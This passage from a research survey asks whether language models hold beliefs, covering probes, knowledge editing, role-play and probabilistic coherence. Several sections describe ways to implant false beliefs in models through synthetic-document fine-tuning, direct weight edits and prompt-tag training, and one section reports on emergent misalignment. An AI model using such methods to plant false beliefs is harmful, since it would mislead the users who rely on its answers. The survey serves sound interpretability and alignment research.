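where M(x) is the model's most likely answer. All paraphrases of the question count as asking about one proposition, so a model that says yes to one wording and no to another doesn't know p. Berglund and colleagues don't claim that the definition is particularly good, and it is both too strict and too lenient. One odd wording that produces a "No" is enough to deny the model knowledge. But the small model that answered "yes" to all 1,200 logic questions would know every proposition, including contradictory ones. Their suggested repair is to require that a model which knows p also knows that "not p" is false.

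The definition also tests recognition. A model might correctly answer "Is Mary Lee Pfeiffer Tom Cruise's mother?", which contains both names, but fail to name the son when given only the mother's name. The definition doesn't require the model to draw any conclusion from p either.

### Drawing a conclusion from given premises

Researchers can test reasoning without retrieval by putting every premise in the prompt. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility (2025)* found that Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 models judged the validity of arguments with 81–91% accuracy without writing any reasoning steps. With written steps, all ten models tested exceeded 89%. The models tended to confuse validity with plausibility, and steering them along a direction for plausibility changed their judgements of validity.

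Some models answer at about chance even when a probe can find the right answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) reports this for questions about cause and effect in which the evidence in the prompt contradicts common sense. About 97% of the time, a linear probe recovered the answer that the evidence supported, but the models' own answers were right only about 50% of the time. A biased cut-off between "yes" and "no" could cause part of this gap, as it did for the small model mentioned above. One way to check is to use the method in *When Long Contexts Break Logic*, which compares each prompt with one of the same length and format that lacks the evidence. This helps to separate a general bias towards one answer from a failure to use or combine the premises.

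The probe may also have learned something other than logic. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) could tell three types of reasoning apart in Qwen3-14B with 100% accuracy, but accuracy fell to chance once they removed the effects of the source, the number of options and the response length. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, found that equally accurate probes can differ greatly in how strongly other features affect them. For probes that distinguished surgeons from nurses in short biographies, changing only the person's gender moved the score by 9% to 42% of the gap between the two occupations. A validity probe therefore needs a similar test that changes the conclusion's plausibility but not the argument's validity.

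Interventions give stronger evidence. Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, looked for the smallest part of the activations that would let Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-12B go on judging arguments like this one:

> If the lamp is old, then it is green. The lamp is green. So the lamp is old.

The models had to answer 1 for valid or 2 for invalid. (This one is invalid, since the lamp could be green without being old.) At a chosen layer, Kean and Boix-Adsera replaced the activation h at every token in one of two ways:

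keep only the subspace: h′ = μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

remove the subspace: h′ = μ + (I − UUᵀ)(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation on unrelated text, and the columns of U span the subspace. If μ = (1, 1), h = (4, 3) and U is the single direction (0, 1), then keeping only the subspace gives (1, 3) and removing it gives (4, 1). They chose U so that keeping only the subspace changed the model's output probabilities as little as possible. Choosing U this way doesn't require knowing the right answers.

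Two directions at layer 22 of Qwen's 36 layers, and one at layer 21 of Gemma's 48, were enough to preserve accuracy on the arguments. With everything else removed, the models still scored 96–99% on average on new arguments, new phrasings and arguments made of nonsense words, but their accuracy on factual questions, memory and multiplication fell to chance or below. Removing only these directions reduced accuracy on the arguments to about 50% and left the other abilities almost unchanged.

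This is strong evidence that the models use these directions to judge the arguments, but weaker evidence that the inference takes place there. The subspace holds only one or two numbers per token, which leaves little room for the premises, and in Qwen those numbers separated valid arguments from invalid ones. The subspace may therefore encode a judgment that earlier layers have already made, which would also explain why earlier layers needed more directions. It doesn't simply encode the choice between "1" and "2", because removing it didn't stop the models from doing other tasks that used the same labels. On a test of deductions with up to three steps, performance fell both when the subspace was removed and when only the subspace was kept, so longer reasoning seems to need it together with something else.

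### A test for reasoning with a fact

The premises in those arguments were in the prompt. To say that a model can reason with a stored fact p, we need evidence that it retrieves p by itself and that its conclusion depends on p. One can test this by choosing an alternative p′ and a set of questions that don't state p. Each question should have one right answer if p holds and another if p′ does, given other facts that the model can recall. The model reasons with p on a question if it gives the first answer normally and the second once researchers have replaced p with p′:

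R(p) = questions with the right answer both before and after the replacement / all questions

Suppose that p is "Dallas is in Texas" and p′ is "Dallas is in California".

| Question about the state containing Dallas | Right answer under p | Right answer under p′ | Model's answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is its capital? | Austin | Sacramento | Austin, Sacramento |
| What is its largest city? | Houston | Los Angeles | Houston, Los Angeles |
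| What is its postal abbreviation? | TX | CA | TX, TX |

R(p) is 2/3. The model may have memorised the abbreviation together with Dallas. Answers to questions that don't depend on p, such as the capital of the state containing Houston, should stay the same. This control matters because an intervention can also change answers it shouldn't affect. *Truth-value judgment in language models (2024)* moved the representation of a premise along a truth direction to see whether a conclusion moved with it. The results suggest that such directions play a part in inference, but irrelevant sentences also changed the probes' outputs.

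Researchers can make the replacement in the activations, or train two copies of a model on documents that differ only in p. Either way, they should use several wordings, ask about the fact in both directions, and report whether the model could write out its steps. A model may score well without drawing every consequence of p. The same is true of people, and formal models of belief have to allow for it. "The model can reason with p" then means that R(p) is high for a stated set of questions, with or without written steps, while the answers to the control questions stay the same.

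## Do models believe what they are trained or asked to say?

A developer can get a model to say that Oslo is in Sweden by changing its weights. A user can do so by stating the claim as a premise in the prompt, or by asking the model to play someone who believes it. These methods roughly correspond to persuading a person, asking them to suppose something, and casting them in a play. In people, only persuasion normally produces a belief. Researchers have tested whether models show a similar difference.

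### Implanting a false fact

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) measures "belief depth", or how closely an implanted fact behaves like one learned in pretraining. It tests whether the model uses the fact in related tasks (generality), keeps to it under challenge (robustness), and has activations that represent it as they represent true facts.

Slocum and colleagues implant facts mainly through synthetic document fine-tuning. They write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the fact is true. A language model then writes 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles and textbook pages. The model under study trains on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages, predicting the next token as in pretraining. The researchers compared this method with two others. One was a persuasive system prompt (the standing instructions at the start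 of a conversation), the best of 20 they tried. The other was AlphaEdit, which rewrites stored associations directly, much as Meng and colleagues did for the Space Needle.

They implanted 24 false facts of four kinds in Llama-3.3-70B, one at a time. The last column gives a result from a smaller model, explained below.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Could a strict probe tell the implanted facts from true ones? |
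|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Not for three of five |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

Another of the false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test how generally models applied it, the researchers gave them tasks such as writing software for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Models that got the fact from a prompt or from documents used it in these tasks, but models edited with AlphaEdit mostly did not.

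Slocum and colleagues tested the robustness of implanted beliefs by warning the models that they had learned something false, asking them to find errors in a text that asserted the implanted fact, and having another model argue against it for four turns. Prompted models often gave the fact up, while models trained on documents mostly kept it, and some tried to persuade the opposing model. Extra reasoning made little difference, and Qwen3-32B changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. The beliefs may be firm, or current training may not teach models to question their assumptions.

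Implanted facts that contradict basic knowledge stayed brittle. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A person who did this would have learned the law as a rule for exercises without believing it. On most measures, the probability a model assigned to the false answer before training accounted for about 60% of the variation in how well the implant worked.

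For the internal test, Slocum and colleagues first used an ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge. It classified most implanted facts, though not the most egregious, as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did the same for prompted models, although those models abandoned the implanted fact when challenged. So a probe can classify a statement as true even when the model isn't committed to it.

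They then built the stricter probe, using Llama-3.1-8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in the same model and trained the probe to separate false statements from true ones, testing it each time on a subject left out of training. It identified all but the most plausible implants as false. However, the synthetic documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have relied on traces of that style, so the result doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the implants.

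### What changes along with an edit?

Someone who changes a belief should also change the beliefs that follow from it. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, using models of about 100 million parameters. They corrected a model that denied, for example, that vipers are vertebrates, and then checked an entailed claim, such as that vipers have brains. The corrections worked almost every time. The models got 58% of the entailed claims right before the correction and 72–76% afterwards, so even the best method closed only about two-fifths of the gap to 100%. After ten corrections in a row, they got 49–61% right.

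Edits also changed beliefs they should not have. Hase and colleagues flipped a model's answers to 10,444 factual claims one at a time and recorded which other answers changed. They could see no reason why those answers were connected to the flipped ones. The most disruptive 5% of flips each turned at least 211 correct answers into wrong ones.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark for such knock-on changes and found that the leading editing methods often missed them. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that questions requiring two facts in sequence are the hardest, and that performance falls further as the number of steps rises. On Cohen and colleagues' benchmark, stating the new fact in the prompt worked best. But prompted models also abandon a fact under pressure, so a model that draws the right consequences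 from a fact may be treating it as a working assumption rather than believing it.

Training on documents spreads a fact further than editing does if the documents are varied. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but generated them from more kinds of instruction, direct answers barely changed, while performance on indirect questions improved greatly. A fact can also spread too far. *What happens when you train models on false facts* used probes to measure how an implanted fact affected other beliefs. In a 3-billion-parameter model, related beliefs moved in the expected direction, but so did control beliefs that should not have changed. An 8-billion-parameter model kept its control beliefs more reliably but did not always update the related ones.

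Training on documents can also change a model's general picture of people. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on four sets of about 12,000 documents each. All four sets described the same uses of AI assistants, but they differed in what the users mainly wanted: to help others, to exploit others, to get ahead legitimately, or just to finish the task. They then fitted a truth direction to the original model, using statements about cities and Spanish vocabulary and the negations of those statements. Along this direction, each trained model represented the claims in its own documents as more true than those in the other three sets. The effect remained when the claims were negated, so it probably wasn't just a response to familiar words.

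This is good evidence that the training changed something the original model already used to mark truth or something close to it. The models also behaved differently. In one game, a model could send part of $10 to another player. The money tripled on the way, and the other player could return some. Models trained on the documents about exploitative users sent an average of $0.08 to a player who had exploited others ten times, but $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided what to return.

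It is harder to say how much of the behaviour comes from belief. When the other player was an AI user with a good record, the model trained on documents about exploitative users and the one trained on documents about helpful users expected about the same return from sending all $10 ($14.90 and $15.20, though it is unclear which figure belongs to which model). Yet the model trained on exploitative users sent $3.70, while the one trained on helpful users sent about $8.60. The documents may therefore have changed what the models try to do as well as what they expect of people.

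### Taking a premise on trust

A premise in the prompt can change how a model represents other statements, even though it doesn't change the weights. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten and colleagues gave models a school science question, relevant premises labeled "correct" or "incorrect", and a proposed answer, then used a truth probe to score the answer. For example, the question might be when New York has its shortest days, and the premises might be that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there.

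One such probe on Llama-2-7B was trained on examples without premises. Its average score was 0.50 when the prompt contained no premises. When the prompt affirmed the premises, the average rose to 0.78 for answers the premises supported and fell to 0.24 for answers they contradicted. When the prompt denied the premises, the averages were 0.59 and 0.41, respectively.

The premises are true facts that the model may already know. Its score for a supported answer should therefore fall to 0.50 or lower if it accepted the denial, but stay at 0.78 if it ignored the label and relied on what it already knew about the premises. The actual score of 0.59 lies in between, so both the label and the model's prior knowledge may have mattered. In later layers, the label had more effect on a model trained to follow instructions than on the version without that training, which suggests that such training makes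 models more inclined to trust what they read.

However, irrelevant text also changed the probes' outputs. For one probe, replacing the premises with random characters changed the output about as much as the real premises did, and unrelated sentences changed it 90% as much. For a similar probe trained on examples that included premises, the figures were 52% for random characters and 58% for unrelated sentences. Some of what looks like reasoning from a premise may therefore be a reaction to the presence of any text.

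Even a clean result would not show that a model believes a claim, because a model that only supposed the claim would draw the same conclusions from it. Belief and supposition lead to different behavior when the supposition ends or someone objects.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to turn such premises into something closer to beliefs in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts. Each document followed a prompt that stated its fact inside a special tag. They then put new false facts in the tag and measured how often the model acted on them without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions, this "belief rate" was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

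The original model's low rate is weak evidence of disbelief, because it often used the fact while citing its source. A person can cite a newspaper and still believe what it printed. The activations give stronger evidence. Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which estimates the words that a middle-layer activation would make more likely in the output. When the original model processed a false fact, the lens often showed words such as "false" and "wrong". In the trained model, these words were about as rare as they were for a true fact. Even so, the trained model abandoned the false fact under questioning more often than models trained on documents about that one fact. Further training that penalised mentions of the prompt raised the belief rate, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that training against a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust.

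### Playing Darwin

A model playing Charles Darwin will say that light travels through the luminiferous aether, a substance physicists no longer believe exists. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) asked whether the model also represents this as true. Their 15 characters were ten historical figures and five typical people of a period. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have accepted ("era-believed") and 120 false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected ("era-false"). A probe that follows only present-day truth should give both kinds low scores.

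They tested Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B, creating characters in several ways. They described the character in the system prompt, gave the model up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, or fine-tuned the model on 300 answers in the character's voice. They also used character training, a deeper method that teaches the model a written account of the character's outlook and then trains it on the character's descriptions of itself. For comparison, they produced emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow bad behaviour, such as giving harmful medical advice, makes it behave badly in general.

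To compare models, they rescaled the truth probe's scores:

calibrated score = (s − f) / (t − f)

Here s is the statement's raw score, and f and t are the average scores of known false and true statements. If f = −2 and t = 3, a statement with a raw score of 0 gets 0.4. The table shows how much false statements rose on this scale in Llama, how often the model stood by a false claim when told that many experts disagree, and how often it reasoned from the claim when answering another question.

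| Training | Rise in truth score | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Fine-tuned models identified as the character 98% of the time, but their era-believed statements averaged 0.43, compared with 0.86 for statements true both then and now. When challenged, the models stood by 65% of the true statements, 14% of the era-believed ones and under 1% of the era-false ones, so politeness alone does not explain why they gave up era-believed claims. A model could withdraw a claim while staying in character. Prompts and examples had similarly little effect on how the models represented truth.

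Character training changed Llama more deeply. The trained model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original. Training also changed the truth direction considerably, so a probe retrained on the new model may measure something slightly different. The retrained probe gave higher scores to statements believed in the character's era and lower scores to modern truths. The rise is more convincing than the fall because only the rise also appeared with the original probe.

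The figures for emergent misalignment are harder to compare because they come from different statements. The rise of 0.28 is for claims that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible, and praise involves values as well as facts. The misaligned Llama also stood by false claims 56% of the time, compared with 35% for ordinary truths. Sturgeon and colleagues take this as evidence that the model wasn't just standing by whatever it had said. But it also suggests that whether a model stands by a claim depends on more than how strongly it believes the claim.

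### One believer or many characters?

Some researchers would say that beliefs belong to the characters a language model produces, and that it is a mistake to test the model itself for beliefs, as these experiments do. On this view, the model can produce many characters, and the helpful assistant is only the one that developers have made most common.

The best evidence for this view comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They asked Gemma-3-27B yes-or-no questions at different points in a conversation, and fitted a direction that separated the activations for factual and non-factual answers. They included prompts that told the model to answer everything with the opposite of the truth, so that the direction would not simply follow whichever answer the situation called for. Their measure was

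margin = sum over questions of (score of the factual answer − score of the non-factual answer)

A negative margin means that the false answers look more factual. The margin became negative during a conversation in which the assistant came to describe itself as a god with insight into chakras, but only for questions related to the conversation. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99% to 95%. When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the margin shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. A science fiction story on a similar subject had much less effect.

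Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was playing a role and had not changed its beliefs. They got similar results by replaying conversations that a different model had written, which makes it less likely that Gemma's own replies had persuaded it. The finding still seems to conflict with that of Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that adopting a character left the truth scores almost unchanged. The kind of claim tested may explain part of the difference. Training data contain a great deal of text that treats the aether as a mistake, but much less that settles what a model should say about its own consciousness.

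Slocum and colleagues found evidence that models can keep a role separate from their beliefs even during training. They trained a model on conversations about implanted facts, with instructions saying that the facts were false and that it should pretend they were true. When they removed the instructions, the model no longer asserted the facts. Labelling the training documents as false had not prevented the model from believing the facts, except for egregiously false ones. They suggest that when a model pretends, training affects a part of it that handles role-play.

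These results support a weaker version of the view. A model playing Darwin still represents the aether as closer to false, as an actor would. If every character were a separate believer, the model should represent the aether much as it represents other things Darwin took to be true. Representations of well-established facts mostly stay the same across roles, and changing them seems to take training well beyond a few hundred lines of dialogue. This gives some reason to attribute belief in these facts to the model and not just to the character speaking. There is less reason to do so for a claim like "I am conscious", where the reading can reverse whenever the speaker changes. For such claims, researchers should report the result for each role instead of choosing one as the model's own belief.

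## Are a model's beliefs consistent with one another?

If a model has beliefs about well-established facts, those beliefs should be consistent with one another. A model with a credence of 0.9 in "Oslo is in Norway" should have a credence of 0.1 in "Oslo is not in Norway". This kind of coherence is one of Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria for belief.

### What the probability axioms require

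Credences are coherent if they obey the three axioms of probability theory. No proposition has a probability below 0. A proposition that is certain to be true has a probability of 1. If two propositions can't both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. Coherence has the following consequences.

| Propositions | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
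| p and not-p | The credences add up to 1 | Rain 0.6, no rain 0.4 |
| "p and q" | The credence is cr(p) × cr(q given p), so it can't exceed the credence in p or in q | Rain 0.6, wind given rain 0.5, "rain and wind" 0.3 |
| Paraphrases | The credences are equal | "It will rain" 0.6, "There will be rain" 0.6 |

One argument for these rules, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, rests on treating a credence as a fair price. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain should be willing to buy or sell, for 70 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain. A bettor can sell it a ticket on each outcome for a total of $1.20 and pay out only $1 whether or not it rains, so the model is certain to lose 20 cents. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a "Dutch book".

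Breaking the rule for "and" also exposes the model to a sure loss. Suppose its credence is 0.5 in rain but 0.6 in "rain and wind". The bettor sells the model the "rain and wind" ticket for 60 cents and buys the "rain" ticket from it for 50 cents, so the model is down 10 cents before the weather is known.

| Weather | Model collects | Model pays out | Model's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain and wind | $1 | $1 | −$0.10 |
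| Rain without wind | $0 | $1 | −$1.10 |
| No rain | $0 | $0 | −$0.10 |

The loss shows that a model's numbers can't all be reasonable estimates at once. This matters even if nobody bets against the model, because a user who relied on those numbers to make decisions could lose in the same way.

*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) points out that a Dutch book alone shows only whether a model's beliefs are incoherent, because doubling the stakes doubles the loss. If the stakes are limited, the size of the loss also indicates how incoherent the beliefs are. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against models' forecasts of events based on stock returns. They found substantial incoherence, which increased when the events had richer logical relationships. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could raise the guaranteed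 profit about tenfold.

### Calibrated but incoherent

Developers more often check whether a model's confidence is calibrated. A model is calibrated if 75% of the statements to which it gives a credence of 0.75 are true, and the same holds for every other credence. Calibration doesn't guarantee coherence, as the following eight statements show.

| Credence | Statements | How many are true |
|---|---|---|
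| 0.75 | Oslo is in Norway; Lima is in Peru; Quito is in Ecuador; Quito is not in Ecuador | 3 of 4 |
| 0.25 | Oslo is not in Norway; Lima is not in Peru; Cairo is in Egypt; Cairo is not in Egypt | 1 of 4 |

The model is perfectly calibrated, but its two credences about Quito add up to 1.5 and its two about Cairo to 0.5.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) give an even simpler case in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. A model that answers 70% of questions correctly and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, even though nobody can use its reports to tell right answers from wrong ones. Calibration also depends on which questions are asked, because the same model would be overconfident on a harder set.

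### CoherenceBench

Matta and colleagues built a benchmark, CoherenceBench, that tests confidence along three axes. Structural coherence means obeying the probability axioms. Faithfulness means giving the same confidence when the question or the answer is reworded. Usefulness covers calibration and whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones.

They compared three ways of estimating a model's confidence in an answer:

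- Stated confidence: the model writes down the probability that its answer is correct.
- True/False: the model judges whether the answer is correct, and the estimate is the probability of "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False".
- Sampling: the model answers the question 16 times, and the estimate is the share of answers with the same meaning.

The main experiment used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and about 1,500 questions per test. Some questions require two steps, such as "What is the currency of the country where the Munch Museum is?" By the probability rule for "and", confidence in the whole answer should equal confidence in the first step (Norway) multiplied by confidence in the second step given the first.

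| Measure | Stated | True/False | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the total over all answers from 1 | 5.06 | 4.13 | 0, by construction |
| Average deviation from the rule for "and" | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Calibration error (0 is best) | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| AUROC for right against wrong answers | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

The model nearly always rated its own answer close to 1, whatever the answer was. If it gave six different answers to a question and rated each at 0.95, the ratings would sum to 5.7, when they should sum to at most 1. Stated confidence does well on the rule for "and" only because multiplying ratings close to 1 gives a number close to 1. These ratings clearly can't be the model's credences, and may just show that a model rarely gives a low rating to an answer it has just written.

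Sampling gives more informative numbers, but it also requires an assumption, that a model gives an answer as often as its confidence in that answer would suggest. A person who is 70% sure that the Munch Museum is in Norway would say "Norway" every time, not seven times out of ten. Matta and colleagues therefore note that a violation could come from incoherent beliefs or from a mismatch between beliefs and sampled answers.

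Their best-known result is that, 31% of the time, the model was more confident on the two-step question than on its second step alone. The second step should be easier, because the prompt supplies the answer to the first. But this figure is weak evidence of incoherence, for two reasons.

Some violations could be due to chance. If the model's most common answer had a true frequency of 80% on both questions, then in 16 samples of each, it would appear more often for the harder question about 41% of the time. Others could arise because the prompt supplies the correct first answer, which the model may not believe. Suppose a model is certain that the Munch Museum is in Sweden. It answers "Swedish krona" to the full question with a confidence of 1, and "Norwegian krone" to the question about Norway's currency with a confidence of 0.9. The test counts this as a violation, although the model is mistaken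 rather than incoherent. The same problem affects the test of the rule for "and".

The evidence from paraphrases is stronger. Matta and colleagues tested nine other models on 35 facts, each worded in about six ways. For five of the models, the average spread in sampled confidence across wordings was more than 0.5, while sampling noise should account for no more than about 0.3. Within the Llama family, the spread rose with size, from 0.25 for the smallest model to 0.63 for the largest. The smallest model may vary less only because it is rarely confident under any wording.

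Improving one kind of consistency doesn't necessarily improve the others. Asking one Llama model to think step by step reduced its calibration error by 22% and its deviation from the rule for "and" by 41%, but hardly changed its sensitivity to paraphrase.

Some consistency tests are also too easy to pass. Mohammad and Hasan point out in *Coherence Under Commitment* that a model can avoid contradicting itself by never committing to a claim or its negation. They therefore measure commitment by adding the probabilities the model gives to the claim and its negation. A model that gives 0.05 to each avoids contradiction, but its total of 0.1 breaks the probability axioms, which require a total of 1.

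### As a conversation grows

A model can also be coherent at every moment but give conflicting answers over time. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports a 54.7% shift in GPT-5's stated beliefs after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety. Grok 4's stated beliefs on political issues shifted by 27.2% after it read texts from the opposing side. Such shifts need not be irrational, since a good argument should change someone's mind. They are more worrying when the added text contains no relevant evidence.

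Consistency is hard to judge from questions with right and wrong answers, because a model may change its answer after working out that the first one was wrong. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models on the Logical Conversation Process* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, and checks whether the model's belief stays consistent as the context grows. Size alone didn't make models more consistent, but further pretraining on code and mathematics helped. The models with this training also made more logical errors, so a model can hold its beliefs more consistently and still reason worse from them.

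### Beliefs that survive other beliefs

Two beliefs can have the same credence but differ in how well they fit with everything else the model takes seriously. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, try to measure this. They start from the Lockean thesis, which says that believing a proposition is having a high enough credence in it:

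P is believed if cr(P) is above a threshold t

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb adds a stronger requirement. One's credence in a belief must stay above the threshold when one conditions on any proposition one doesn't disbelieve, whether one believes it or suspends judgement on it. Conditioning on a proposition means supposing it is true and adjusting one's other credences accordingly. The requirement excludes disbelieved propositions because almost no belief would survive supposing that it was false.

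Leitgeb's condition is all or nothing, so a belief that fails once counts the same as one that fails every time. Dies and colleagues instead measure the fraction of cases in which it survives:

stability(P) = number of x for which cr(P given x) > t / number of all x

where x ranges over every proposition, other than P, that the model doesn't disbelieve.

Suppose that a model has views on five propositions:

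- It believes "Oslo is in Norway" (0.90), "Paris is in France" (0.91) and "Bergen is in Norway" (0.55).
- It suspends judgement on "Oslo is in Sweden".
- It disbelieves "Paris is in Peru".

Dies and colleagues set the threshold at the lowest credence among the model's beliefs, which here is 0.55. The table shows the credence in each belief after conditioning on each proposition the model doesn't disbelieve.

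| Belief | Given Oslo in Norway | Given Paris in France | Given Bergen in Norway | Given Oslo in Sweden | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo is in Norway | – | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Paris is in France | 0.91 | – | 0.91 | 0.91 | 3/3 |
| Bergen is in Norway | 0.60 | 0.55 | – | 0.10 | 1/3 |

The model is about equally confident about Oslo and Paris, but its belief about Oslo is less stable because it hasn't ruled out Sweden. Only the belief about Paris meets Leitgeb's condition. The belief about Bergen fails the condition even when the model's credence is conditioned on an irrelevant fact about Paris, because that credence stays at the threshold and the condition requires it to be above the threshold.

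### Measuring stability in real models

Dies and colleagues estimated credences with the three-valued probe described earlier, which classifies statements as true, false or neither. They counted these classes as belief, disbelief and suspended judgement. For conditional credences, they gave the model sentences of the form "Given x, P" and trained a second probe on the activations. The thresholds were between 0.36 and 0.56, so some of what they counted as belief was weak.

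They tested 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. For each model they averaged stability over all its beliefs. The median of these averages was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for definitions. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

A belief's credence accounted for less than half of the variation in its stability, with a median of 39–47% depending on the subject. After allowing for credence, the same beliefs tended to be unusually stable or fragile in 99% of pairs of models, though the typical correlation was only 0.23–0.31. This agreement suggests that the measure isn't just noise. But Dies and colleagues caution that all the models were tested on the same statements with the same kind of probe, so the shared pattern could come from the statements or the method rather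 than from how each model's beliefs are related.

The second probe's training labels add to this concern because they ignore whether x is evidence for or against P. The label for "Given x, P" was the label for P when x was true or neither, and "neither" when x was false. Low stability might therefore show that preceding text easily disturbs a statement's activations, as irrelevant sentences did in earlier experiments with truth probes. A different way of estimating conditional credences ranked beliefs similarly but put most stability scores close to 1, so a score such as 0.88 means little outside this method.

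Dies and colleagues tested whether stability predicts behaviour by pairing beliefs that had almost equal credences but different stability. They asked each model whether the statements were true, then challenged its answer three times with remarks such as "I'm not convinced." They measured how much the probability of the model's first answer moved, up or down, after each challenge. This probability moved more on average for the less stable beliefs in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

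The differences were small, with medians of about 1 to 3 percentage points. In 24 of the 36 combinations the 95% confidence interval included zero, and in one it was entirely negative. The results are some evidence that the measure predicts how easily pressure changes an answer, but it would be a poor guide to any particular belief. High stability isn't always good, since a false belief that no evidence could change would be very stable.

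Dies and colleagues also checked whether the credences for P, for x and for "Given x, P" could all come from one coherent set. For every model and subject, at most 0.21% of pairs were exactly coherent. But making a pair coherent typically required adjusting each probability by only 1.5 percentage points for cities, 5.2 for medicines and 6.2 for definitions. The models' measured credences were therefore close to coherent for pairs of statements, though credences can be coherent for every pair and still be incoherent as a whole.

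### Should a model be coherent at all?

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish being irrational, which means breaking norms that apply to you, from being arational, which means that the norms don't apply. They give the example of a toaster, which has no consistent beliefs but is arational rather than irrational. They argue that a model with only pretraining is also arational. Its task is to model its training text, and that text contains contradictions, so a model that does its task well may reproduce them.

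Hofweber and colleagues think training for truthfulness changes this, because the model's internal states are then supposed to be true. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so logical consistency becomes a norm for such a model. For credences, they use an argument by the philosopher James Joyce that doesn't rely on bets. It measures inaccuracy by the squared distance between each credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. The table compares the incoherent credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain with a coherent pair.

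| Credences in rain and no rain | Inaccuracy if it rains | Inaccuracy if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 | 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 |

Joyce proved that for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that are closer to the truth in every case. If the goal is accurate credences, this is a reason to make them coherent, whether they belong to a person or a model.

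The argument depends on what post-training rewards. Raters who try to reward true answers can reward only those they believe are true, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge, and raters may also reward answers for being pleasant or confident. If so, post-training shapes the model's states for several purposes, some of which may conflict with accuracy.

To apply the norm, one also has to say what a model's credences are. Hofweber and colleagues ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and define

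cr(p) = probability of assenting / (probability of assenting + probability of dissenting)

If the model has a 60% chance of answering "yes", a 15% chance of answering "no" (counting equivalent answers in each case), and a 25% chance of avoiding the question, then cr(p) is 0.60/0.75, or 0.8. The definition doesn't force cr(p) and cr(not-p) to add up to 1, so we can still test whether the model is coherent. But a model with a bias towards "yes", like the small one that accepted all 1,200 conclusions, would look incoherent even if its activations distinguished true from false. The definition also fails for a model that lies, because it relies only on the model's answers.

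Even clear inconsistency is hard to interpret, because a model may contradict itself either by falling short of the norm of consistency or by learning faithfully from contradictory text. To separate these two causes, Hofweber and colleagues propose training models from scratch on text whose consistency researchers control. They report that in early work of this kind, a model's probabilities tracked how inconsistent the text was, but its updating after edits fell far short of the Bayesian ideal.

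They also doubt that norms for changing beliefs over time apply to language models, because it is unclear what would count as a model's evidence. This doubt seems weaker for current agents, which run tests and read the results.

### Belief without a standard

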